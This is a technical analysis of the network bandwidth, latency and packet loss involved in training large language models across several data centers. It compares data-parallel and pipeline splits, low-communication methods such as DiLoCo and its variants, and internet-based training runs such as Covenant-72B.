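In a synchronous run over several sites, no site can finish a step until it has the other sites' results. The amount of data sent between sites depends on how developers divide the model. Tensor and expert parallelism exchange data too often for a long link, which leaves data parallelism and pipeline parallelism. With data parallelism, each site holds complete copies of the model, while with pipeline parallelism, each site holds some of the layers and the activations for every token pass through all the sites in turn.

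### The traffic of a data-parallel split

When each site holds complete copies of the model, it adds up the gradients from its own copies and sends the total to the other site. At two bytes per gradient, the total for a model with *P* parameters is 2*P* bytes. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore requires sending 800 GB in each direction per step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the average is 80 GB/s, or 640 Gb/s, which a single 800 Gb/s port can carry.

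For more than two sites, the ring all-reduce formula applies to sites instead of accelerators. Each of *K* sites sends 2(*K* − 1)/*K* × 2*P* bytes per step. In the example, that is 800 GB for two sites, 1.2 TB for four and never more than 1.6 TB. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (Palak, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula to estimate how long an exchange takes over a slow link.

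Adding accelerators doesn't change the traffic per step, but it makes each step shorter, so the link has to be faster. A step takes 6*PB*/(*GF*) seconds, where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, *G* is the number of accelerators and *F* is the number of operations each performs per second. Dividing 2*P* bytes by that time gives an average rate between two sites of

*GF*/(3*B*) bytes per second in each direction

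Model size cancels out, because a larger model has more gradients to send but also takes proportionally longer to compute. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 10 million tokens per batch and 400 trillion operations per second per GPU.

| GPUs at both sites together | Time per step, 400 billion parameters | Average rate in each direction |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 10 s | 640 Gb/s |
| 16,384 | 3.7 s | 1.7 Tb/s |
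| 100,000 | 0.6 s | 11 Tb/s |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 s | 107 Tb/s |

Even the last figure is only about a quarter of the 400 Tb/s that Microsoft gave for its AI network in 2025. At that point, however, a step is so short that a 20-millisecond delay would take up a third of it. A larger batch lowers the rate, up to the critical batch size. Mixture-of-experts models raise it, because each token uses only some of the parameters but the sites must exchange gradients for all of them. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, the model has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so its traffic is 18 times what the formula gives.

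### Why sites sum locally first

The 800 GB figure holds only if each site adds up its own gradients before sending anything. Suppose two sites each have 64 copies of the model, and all 128 form a single ring. Each copy then sends almost 1.6 TB to the next. If the ring visits all the copies at one site before moving to the other, only one connection crosses between the sites in each direction, carrying 1.6 TB. If neighbors in the ring alternate between sites, 64 connections cross in each direction, carrying about 102 TB in total. Local summing reduces the traffic each way to 800 GB, however many copies there are.

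NVIDIA's software for training across several data centers sums gradients the way GPUs in a rack do, with a data center in place of the rack. Each GPU exchanges only its own piece of the total within its data center with its counterpart in the other data center.

Summing gradients within each building first can take more memory. Meta's 100,000-GPU runs use fully sharded data parallelism, in which the copies of the model divide the parameters among themselves and each fetches the missing ones shortly before it needs them. If those copies are in different buildings, both parameters and gradients have to cross between buildings. Hybrid sharding instead keeps a full set of parameters in each building, so only gradients cross, but each GPU has to store more of the model, which leaves less room for activations.

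Li and colleagues at Meta and Harvard measured this tradeoff with a 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s. Hybrid sharding limited the GPUs to two sequences of text at a time instead of four. It made training slightly slower when the link between the simulated buildings was moderately oversubscribed, but 6.83 percent faster at a ratio of 1:16. The team expects hybrid sharding to become more attractive in very large runs, because the critical batch size will often limit GPUs to one sequence at a time anyway, so its memory use matters less.

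### Hiding the exchange behind computation

A link with exactly the average bandwidth would be too slow. If the exchange started only after the computing finished, a 640 Gb/s link would turn a 10-second step into a 20-second one. A link ten times as fast would still add a second.

Developers therefore send each layer's gradients during the backward pass, as they do inside a single data center. With sharded parameters, each layer's parameters also arrive during the previous layer's computation in the forward pass. Li and colleagues note that only the first layer's exchange then has no computation to overlap with. In a 400-billion-parameter model with 100 equal layers, one layer's gradients total 8 GB and take 10 milliseconds to send over a 6.4 Tb/s link, plus the travel time.

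The order of the work also affects how much bandwidth is needed. If the GPUs process a batch in 16 portions, one after another, a layer's gradients are complete only when the last portion has passed back through it. The backward pass takes about two-thirds of the computing time, or 6.7 of the 10 seconds, but the last portion accounts for only 0.42 seconds. Sending 800 GB in that time would require about 15 Tb/s, 24 times the average rate. Schedules that run several portions through one layer before moving to the next can complete some gradients earlier and spread the traffic out. Meta's current pipeline schedule, DoraPP, works this way.

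### The traffic of a pipeline split

When sites hold different layers, they exchange activations instead of parameter gradients. At each layer boundary, each token is represented by *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width. At two bytes per number, a batch of *B* tokens sends 2*Bd* bytes forward, and the backward pass returns the same amount. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so a batch of 10 million tokens sends 328 GB each way, compared with 812 GB for a data-parallel split.

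The two splits send equal amounts of data when *B* = *P*/*d*. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) lists the sizes and widths of five models, and the table shows the traffic calculated from them.

| Model | Parameters | Data-parallel split, each way | Pipeline split, 10 million tokens, each way | Batch at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.24 billion | 14 GB | 82 GB | 1.8 million tokens |
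| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.8 billion | 66 GB | 102 GB | 6.4 million tokens |
| Mixtral 8x7B (mixture of experts) | 46.7 billion | 93 GB | 82 GB | 11 million tokens |
| Llama 3 405B | 406 billion | 812 GB | 328 GB | 25 million tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3 (mixture of experts) | 685 billion | 1,370 GB | 143 GB | 96 million tokens |

Data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters and does not depend on batch size. Adding layers or experts therefore increases it, and doubling the width roughly quadruples it. Pipeline traffic grows in proportion to batch size and width, but adding layers or experts does not change it. If traffic volume were the only consideration, developers would choose a pipeline split for mixture-of-experts models and a data-parallel split for smaller dense models (those without experts) that train on large batches.

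The pipeline figures assume that each portion of text crosses between the sites once in each direction. Engineers often cut the model into more chunks than there are groups of GPUs and assign the chunks to the groups in turn, because this leaves the GPUs idle for less time. A portion of text may then cross several times. In Chen and colleagues' two-site example, a schedule that passes through the groups and back doubles the traffic, and one that loops around them twice triples it.

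Delay is a separate problem for pipelines. In a standard schedule, each group alternates between the forward pass of one portion and the backward pass of another. When a group waits for data from the other site, it can delay the portions behind it, so the total delay grows with the number of portions. Chen and colleagues wrote software that reorders the work and, where memory allows, keeps more portions in progress at once. Their schedules shortened training time by up to 33.6 percent compared with standard schedules that used the same memory.

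They tested the software on 32 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer in Switzerland, adding artificial delays between two halves of the machine. With no delay, the best standard schedule took 0.118 seconds per portion. When every message between the halves arrived 76 milliseconds late, the new software took 0.115 seconds, with twice the activation memory and twice the batch size. When low bandwidth made each transfer take 76 milliseconds, the best result was 0.144 seconds. Extra memory can make up for distance much better than for low bandwidth.

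Developers may also choose a pipeline split for reasons other than speed, such as keeping training data in-house. *GeoPipe* (2025) proposes running a model's first and last layers, which handle the training data directly, in a company's own building and the rest in a public cloud. Its test system had 64 Huawei Ascend processors in three data centers.

### Studies that favor the pipeline split

Chen and colleagues simulated training Llama 3 405B across two sites. With 4 GB/s between the sites, the pipeline split was up to 3.05 times as fast as the data-parallel one. The gap narrowed as bandwidth increased and became negligible above 1,024 GB/s, or about 8 Tb/s. Delays of 4 to 128 milliseconds made little difference, because each group spent about 109 milliseconds on the forward pass of each portion. At 64 GB/s, pipeline training still took 1.3 times as long as at a single site.

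Palak and colleagues measured both splits on only six GPUs in three data centers with artificial delays. At a delay of 40 milliseconds, the data-parallel split took more than 15 times as long per step as training in one data center. The pipeline split slowed down less, but it too spent about 90 percent of its time on communication.

Most of that slowdown came from the software. PyTorch, the training framework they used, opened only one network connection between each pair of machines, and the speed of a single connection fell from 1.2 Gb/s at 10 milliseconds of latency to 0.3 Gb/s at 40. Opening several connections at once raised the combined speed to 5 Gb/s, but 800 GB of gradients would still take 21 minutes to cross. Results from ordinary cloud connections are therefore weak evidence about companies that own the fiber between their sites.

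### What Meta runs in production

Meta chose data parallelism between buildings for its runs on 100,000 GPUs. Li and colleagues report that 11.3 percent of all traffic in this deployment crosses between buildings. The 99th-percentile delay, which only one message in a hundred exceeds, is 40 microseconds within a building and 85 microseconds between buildings. If the extra 45 microseconds were all travel time, they would correspond to about 9 km of fiber. Meta has used this arrangement since it trained Llama 4, with high GPU utilization and a stable network. Those runs are strong evidence for training across neighboring buildings, but they did not involve links of hundreds of kilometers.

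Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) confirms that the company made the same choice for that model and trained it across multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour.

Li and colleagues tested both splits on small groups of GPUs to find out whether data parallelism would remain the better choice over longer and slower links. They trained the 17-billion-parameter dense model on the research cluster of 64 H100s, using software to limit the bandwidth between GPUs in different simulated buildings. For a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion parameters, they used 128 H100s on a production testbed of separate clusters. They switched off 44 of the 48 links between two of these clusters to create a ratio of 1:16.

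| Model | Hardware | Condition | Faster split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 billion parameters, dense | 64 H100s | 1:16 oversubscription, 44 portions per step | Data-parallel, by 28.47% |
| 40 billion parameters, 128 experts | 128 H100s | 1:16 oversubscription | Pipeline, by 49.4% |
| Dense production model | 100,000 GPUs, simulated | Four times the usual oversubscription | Data-parallel; pipeline up to 6.60% slower |

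The result for the dense model seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, but the two groups tested different conditions. In the Meta experiment, each chunk of the pipeline was a single layer, and every portion crossed between the buildings twice per chunk. With 44 portions, each layer required 88 transfers per step. The data-parallel split needed two exchanges per layer, one for its parameters and one for its gradients. When Li and colleagues reduced the batch to 22 portions, the two splits were about equally fast, and with fewer portions the pipeline was faster. The better choice therefore depends on batch size and chunk size as well as on the link.

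The result for the mixture-of-experts model agrees with the formulas. Adding experts increased the data-parallel traffic and left the pipeline traffic unchanged, so the pipeline's advantage grew with the number of experts. Many of the largest recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, so Meta's production choice is a less certain guide for future runs.

Li and colleagues used a simulator, which Meta also uses in production, to study placement at the scale of 100,000 GPUs and the effect of delay on training time. They did not test the alternatives on that many real GPUs. In the simulation, raising the link delay from 50 microseconds to 1 millisecond lengthened a step by 7 percent with the data-parallel split and 10 percent with the pipeline split, assuming no lost packets. When 1,024 GPUs shared one data-parallel ring, however, a 1-millisecond delay made steps several times as long, because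 each round of the ring moved only a small piece of data. Spreading the same GPUs over more buildings slowed the pipeline split more, because more neighboring groups were in different buildings.

Because so many settings interact, the team wrote a program that searches for the fastest combination. On the testbeds, it improved on Meta's production settings by up to 64.62 percent for the dense model and 54.39 percent for the mixture-of-experts model. In the 100,000-GPU simulation, where data parallelism between buildings was already the best choice, the improvement was only 1 to 8 percent.

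### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km

The most direct published test of synchronous training over a long distance comes from NVIDIA. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in an Oracle data center in Chicago. They then trained it on 1,536 GPUs in Chicago and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Because both runs used the same number of GPUs, the difference in speed shows how much the split slowed training.

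The software summed gradients within each site before exchanging them between sites. Each site kept a full set of optimizer data, the records needed to update each parameter. The software sent data between the sites in chunks while the GPUs were computing. Together, the two sites reached over 96 percent of the single site's speed. The GPUs ran at 49 percent of their peak speed, down from 51 percent.

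The round trip between the sites took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time light takes to travel through 2,000 km of fiber. The cable route was probably much longer than the direct distance, and equipment along the way may have added some delay. If the GPUs were H100s and the batch was 10 million tokens, a step would have taken about 14 seconds, and the round trip would have been less than 0.2 percent of that.

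On the same assumptions, the 680 GB of gradients would have needed an average of only 400 Gb/s in each direction. A run on 100,000 GPUs with the same batch would need about 13 Tb/s. The test is therefore good evidence that a distance of 1,000 km does not prevent synchronous training, but weaker evidence that the largest runs would slow down as little.

NVIDIA ran the test itself to present new features of its software. It does not report the bandwidth between the sites, the batch size or the length of the run, all of which an outsider would need to check the result. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since NVIDIA lists 375 servers with eight GPUs each, which would make 3,000 GPUs instead of 3,072.

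### Reinforcement learning needs less exchange

In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Developers can run generation and training on separate groups of GPUs: the samplers generate the answers, and the trainer updates the parameters. Each copy of the model can generate answers without exchanging gradients with any other copy. Generation is often the slowest part of the process, according to *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), so a large share of the work can take place far from the trainer.

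The samplers send their answers and scores to the trainer. This data is small, since ten million tokens at four bytes each come to 40 MB. The trainer has to send its updated parameters to every site that generates answers, which for a 400-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter means 800 GB per site. Unlike a gradient exchange, this transfer doesn't have to finish before work can continue, because samplers can keep using parameters that are a few steps old.

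Sending all the parameters can still be slow. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run spread over many locations in which distributing a 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 0.6 Gb/s.

Most of this data does not need to be sent. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the parameters that samplers use stay the same from one step to the next. The trainer keeps a precise copy of each parameter, but samplers use a version rounded to 16 bits, and a change smaller than about 1/256 of the parameter is usually lost in rounding. Reinforcement learning typically changes a parameter by around 0.000003 per step, while a parameter of 0.02 would have to change by about 0.00008 for its rounded value to change. The trainer can therefore send only the values that changed, and samplers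 can reconstruct the new model exactly.

Hu and colleagues found similar results for models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. After compression, their method sent 60 to 101 times less data than a full update. At those ratios, the 800 GB in the example would shrink to between 8 and 13 GB.

In *RL over Commodity Networks*, Ruan and Luo (2026) used the same idea to spread reinforcement learning across up to four regions with ordinary network connections. Their system came within 8.91 percent of the speed of an ideal single data center. The models had only 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

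At least one company, the programming-tool maker Cursor, has used such a system for a commercial model. It trained Composer 2 in one region and generated answers in others. The trainer uploaded compressed model updates to shared online storage after every step, and each cluster downloaded them separately, according to Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket*. Fireworks, which supplied the system for generating answers, quotes a Cursor engineer who said the run used three or sometimes four clusters around the world. Fireworks was promoting its own service, but Hugging Face's description of Cursor's report supports the claim that the run spanned several regions.

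The saving does not extend to traffic among the trainer's own GPUs, because nearly all of the gradients are nonzero and over 99 percent of the trainer's high-precision parameters change at every step. A developer who splits the trainer between sites and updates it at every step must therefore send as much gradient data as in any other synchronous run.

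## Training with infrequent exchange between sites

Synchronous training sends a full set of gradients between sites at every step. In low-communication training, each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). They developed it from federated learning, in which separate devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

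### One round of DiLoCo

A DiLoCo run repeats the same round many times:

1. All sites start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for *H* steps with an ordinary optimizer, the program that turns gradients into parameter changes. The sites exchange nothing during these steps.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from those it started with. The result, called the outer gradient, has one number per parameter.
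4. The sites average their outer gradients with an all-reduce.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting parameters. Every site begins the next round with the result.

With *M* copies, if θ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ_m is copy *m* after *H* steps, the outer optimizer receives

Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ(θ − θ_m)

Douillard and colleagues update θ using Nesterov momentum, which adds part of the movement from earlier rounds to the current one. Subtracting Δ from θ directly would make the new model the average of the copies, which worked poorly in tests.

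The method can reduce model quality because the copies drift apart during a round. After 50 steps, a site is computing gradients for its own copy, which now differs slightly from the others. Averaging the improved copies may produce a worse model than synchronizing the sites at every step.

### Average traffic and bursts

An outer gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the sites exchange it once every *H* steps, so average traffic falls by a factor of *H*. With 10-second steps, the 400-billion-parameter model in the previous section needed an average of 640 Gb/s in each direction between two sites. With *H* = 100, each site sends the same 800 GB every 1,000 seconds, an average of 6.4 Gb/s. Sending each value in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces this to 1.6 Gb/s.

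If the sites had to wait for each exchange, a link with only the average bandwidth would leave the accelerators idle half the time, as in synchronous training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated this for Llama 3.1 405B with 26-second steps. Keeping the accelerators busy 95 percent of the time required 324 Gb/s with ordinary data parallelism and 34 Gb/s with *H* = 100, only a tenfold reduction.

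A company with its own fiber can easily supply 640 Gb/s, so it has little need for DiLoCo at this scale. The savings matter more for sites with ordinary internet connections, or for very large runs with short steps. For the million-GPU run in the previous section, *H* = 100 would reduce the average data rate from 107 Tb/s to about 1 Tb/s, and a 20-millisecond delay would occur once every 100 steps instead of every step.

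### The effect on model quality

The first experiments used models with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main test, Douillard and colleagues trained eight copies of a 150-million-parameter model with *H* = 500. They measured perplexity, which indicates how unsure a model is about the next token, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same computation and number of steps. Ordinary training with smaller batches and eight times as many steps reached 14.72 with the same computation, but would have taken eight times as long.

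Lengthening the interval between exchanges from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Adding copies beyond eight brought little benefit. Every copy trained for the same number of steps, so 64 copies used eight times as much computation as eight, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96.

Charles and colleagues then tested how the results change with model size. They tuned the settings separately for models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the resulting patterns to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion. Every model used 20 training tokens per parameter, and the main tests used *H* = 30. The table shows how each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, differed from the loss from ordinary training.

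| Parameters | One copy | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. According to the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, a loss 1.1 percent higher is equivalent to training with about a fifth less computation, and the 0.3 percent gap with four copies is equivalent to training with about 6 percent less.

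The gap shrinks as models grow, and the researchers expect DiLoCo to become better than ordinary training at large sizes. Their fitted curves cross at about 4 billion parameters for four copies and 10 billion for eight. But with four copies, the 10-billion-parameter model was still 0.3 percent worse than with ordinary training, and the gap was no smaller than at 2.4 billion. The larger models' settings may not have been ideal, since the team predicted them instead of tuning them. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about extending the curves to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

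The lower loss in the one-copy column comes entirely from the outer optimizer, because a single copy has no other copies to exchange with. A developer could use the same optimizer at a single site. Compared with training one copy this way, splitting the 10-billion-parameter run into four copies raised the loss by about 0.5 percent.

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, and the best batch size for eight copies of the model is about twice that for one. This partly relaxes the batch-size limit on very large clusters.

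### Spreading the exchange over time

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of the waiting through three changes to DiLoCo (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, 2025). It divides the model into fragments of three layers each and exchanges them at different times. It also continues training while a fragment is in transit and sends each value in 4 bits.

In the 400-billion-parameter example, a model with about 100 layers would have 33 fragments. Each fragment is about 6 GB at 4 bits per value, and a site sends one roughly every three steps. Sending it over a 1.6 Gb/s link takes 30 seconds, or three steps, so the link can run continuously at the average rate. By the time the averaged fragment arrives, the local one has changed, so the site blends the two. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, delays of up to 10 steps raised the loss by less than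 0.2 percent. Douillard and colleagues recommend a delay of at most five steps, because longer overlaps save little additional time.

They compared the complete method with ordinary training on a model with 1 billion parameters, using two copies and *H* = 100.

| Training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, Streaming DiLoCo | Data exchanged, ordinary training | Data exchanged, Streaming DiLoCo |
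|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 441 TB | 1.10 TB |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 1,767 TB | 4.42 TB |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 4,418 TB | 11.05 TB |

The 400-fold reduction comes from exchanging data 100 times less often and sending values a quarter of the size. The losses were measured in real training, but the speed figures come from a simulator. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the simulator predicts that keeping the accelerators busy 95 percent of the time would take 1 to 5 Gb/s between sites, compared with 300 Gb/s for ordinary training.

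Exchanging the model in fragments may also be necessary for stability. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports tests that kept the overlap but exchanged the whole model at once, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. With an overlap of five steps, training broke down after about 900 steps at *H* = 100 and about 500 steps at *H* = 30. The researchers wrote their own version because the original code was not public, but they checked the details with its developers.

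DiLoCo also needs about two-thirds more memory for parameters and optimizer data, because each site stores the shared model and the outer optimizer's records as well as its own copy of the model. With Streaming DiLoCo, a site can keep most of the extra data in the servers' ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time onto the accelerators. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the accelerators then need only about 2 percent more memory.

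### Letting sites run at their own speed

In both versions, all sites must still complete the same steps before they can combine their results, so a failure at one can stop the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of accelerators, called a learner, trains without waiting for the others. A central program running on ordinary processors keeps the shared model.

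At each step, the central program collects one fragment from the learners that are ready. It can proceed with only one learner, but it waits briefly for more when time allows. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text, updates the fragment and sends it back. A learner that fails drops out of the average until it returns.

With eight learners, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training. On vision benchmarks, the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. Scores were similarly close for models with up to 9 billion parameters and for mixture-of-experts models that use up to 3.8 billion parameters per token.

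In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88 percent of the cluster's time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that continues on the remaining chips after each failure. In training experiments, the failures had almost no effect on benchmark scores. The actual hardware had only thousands of chips, so the time saved at a million chips remains a prediction.

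To test mixed hardware, the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four learners with one generation of TPU and four with another. The slowest learner was 18 percent behind the fastest, and they added 10 percent random variation.

| When the central program combines results | Useful time | Text score | Vision score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After all eight learners report | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| After the first learner reports | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
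| After the first, plus a short wait for others | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

The short wait recovers nearly all the quality that would be lost by averaging whichever learner finished first. An operator could therefore use an older and a newer site in the same run without slowing the newer one.

Benchmark averages can hide differences between models. After identical fine-tuning, the 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than the ordinarily trained one on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), but higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8). The Decoupled DiLoCo paper also cites a contrary result from Acker and colleagues, whose version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training.

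### Training runs over the internet

The largest public runs of this kind have used ordinary internet connections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (March 2026) described a model in *Covenant-72B* with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. They called it the largest pre-training run over globally distributed hardware to date.

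Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs could take part. Each training round combined updates from up to 20 participants, averaging 16.9, and at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. A blockchain-based system paid them. It also tested whether updates improved the model's predictions on small samples of text, in order to exclude useless or dishonest contributions.

The participants used SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo with much stronger compression. It divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 for its position, so a block takes 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per value would take 131,072 bits, 146 times as many. Each participant carries what it did not send into its next update, so small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to send.

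In each round, participants trained for 20 minutes (30 steps) and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Lidin and colleagues give bandwidth limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads, but these do not fit the other figures. One update is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at 500 Mb/s would take 10 minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs.

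| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 112 H100s at 14 locations |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Up to 20 participants with 8 or more B200s each |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with 80.6 against 84.3. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, with nearly twice as much text. The comparison shows that the method can produce a competent model of this size, but measuring how much the infrequent exchange reduced quality would require training the same model on the same data at a single site.

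Frontier runs use far more computation. The 18,500 H100s in the earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 405B would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days, 80 times the total for Covenant-72B. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest internet runs at about a thousandth of the computation used for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B does not change that ratio much, and developers have released newer frontier models since.

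### How much further internet training could grow

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but does not expect it this decade. The computation used in the largest internet runs has grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years.

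The estimate depends mainly on how much hardware people would contribute. Epoch AI uses two earlier projects as guides. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, reached a peak of 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt data center that could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these, Epoch AI concludes that internet training networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as large and, with longer runs, could train models using 50 to 5,000 times as much computation.

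The lower end of that range depends on the starting point. Epoch AI puts Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, and Folding@home's peak was less than three times that. But the batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report imply only about 8 × 10^16 with 20 participants, which is a thirtieth of Folding@home's peak. Epoch AI also writes that the current pace could last for three to six years, which is too long, because at 20-fold growth per year even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three.

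Both reference projects also had an easier task, because Folding@home's volunteers and Bitcoin's miners can work almost independently, whereas training participants have to combine their results. In the Covenant-72B design, each participant downloads everyone else's update, so the traffic grows with the number of participants. With 1,000 participants, each would download about 2 TB per round. At 4 Gb/s, that would take more than an hour, over three times as long as the training itself. A larger network would need to combine updates as they pass between participants, as a ring all-reduce does, or exchange them less often.

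Training with more copies would also use computation less efficiently. From the scaling-law results, Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If the penalty kept growing at the same rate beyond eight copies, 10,000 copies would need six times as much computation as training at a single site. The early test with 64 copies suggests the real penalty could be higher. A company combining a few large sites would avoid most of this penalty, but the controlled comparisons described here stop at models with 10 billion parameters, far smaller than those such a company would want to train.

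## Switches and optical links between sites

Sites that train a model in step exchange hundreds of gigabits to many terabits per second, over fiber that may be hundreds of kilometers long. Engineers designed RDMA and most data center switches for much shorter cables. On a long link, a sender can transmit a large amount of data before a signal of a problem at the other end reaches it.

### Data in flight

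Data takes 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of fiber, so it takes 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km, and the sender waits at least 10 milliseconds for a reply. An 800 Gb/s port sends 100 GB per second, so it sends 1 GB in those 10 milliseconds. This amount is the bandwidth-delay product, which is bandwidth multiplied by round-trip time. To keep the link full, the sender must be able to send that much data before receiving confirmation that any of it arrived.

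| Length of fiber | Round trip | Data in flight at 800 Gb/s | Packets of 4 KB | Useful share of the link at a loss rate of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 microsecond | 100 KB | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 10 km | 100 microseconds | 10 MB | 2,500 | 98% |
| 100 km | 1 millisecond | 100 MB | 25,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | 1 GB | 250,000 | 29% |

The last column assumes go-back-N, the resending method that RDMA adapters traditionally use. When a packet is lost, the receiver discards everything after it, and the sender resends from that packet onward. Each loss therefore wastes about one round trip of sending. With *W* packets in flight and a fraction *p* lost, the sender transmits about 1 + *pW* packets for each one it delivers, so the useful share of the link is 1/(1 + *pW*). The table also assumes that one stream fills the port. Several smaller streams would waste less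 of the link, because a loss interrupts only one of them.

Newer network adapters use selective repeat, which resends only the missing packets. This avoids most unnecessary retransmission, but recovery still takes at least one round trip, and an all-reduce cannot finish until the last packet arrives.

RoCE networks are usually designed to avoid losing any packets. When a switch's queue is nearly full, the switch sends a pause signal to the device at the other end of the cable. That device keeps sending until the signal arrives, and the data already in the fiber still reaches the switch, so the switch needs enough free memory to hold one round trip of data. At 800 Gb/s, that is 100 KB for a 100-meter cable and 1 GB for a 1,000 km link. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering*, use a vendor's guidelines to calculate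 a consistent figure of about 500 MB for each queue on a 400 Gb/s link of the same length, which is more than ordinary switches have. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) works out a more extreme case, in which 2.8 GB of data is sent during the 56 milliseconds before a pause signal takes effect.

### How many packets long links lose

Packet loss rates depend heavily on who runs the link. *SDR-RDMA* (Khalilov, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests between two Swiss sites about 350 km apart, over a 100 Gb/s connection from a publicly funded internet provider. Between one in 10,000 and one in 100 packets of about 1 KB were lost. For 8 KB packets, the range was one in 1,000 to more than one in 10. The rates varied up to a thousandfold between trials with the same packet size, and the researchers suspect congestion in the provider's switches.

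Data from 15 Microsoft data centers show that the loss rate on private optical networks can be as low as one in 100 million packets. At that rate, go-back-N would waste only about 0.25 percent of an 800 Gb/s link over 1,000 km. At one loss in 1,000 packets, a single stream would get less than half a percent of the link. A company with private fiber can therefore use much simpler recovery methods than one that shares a provider's network.

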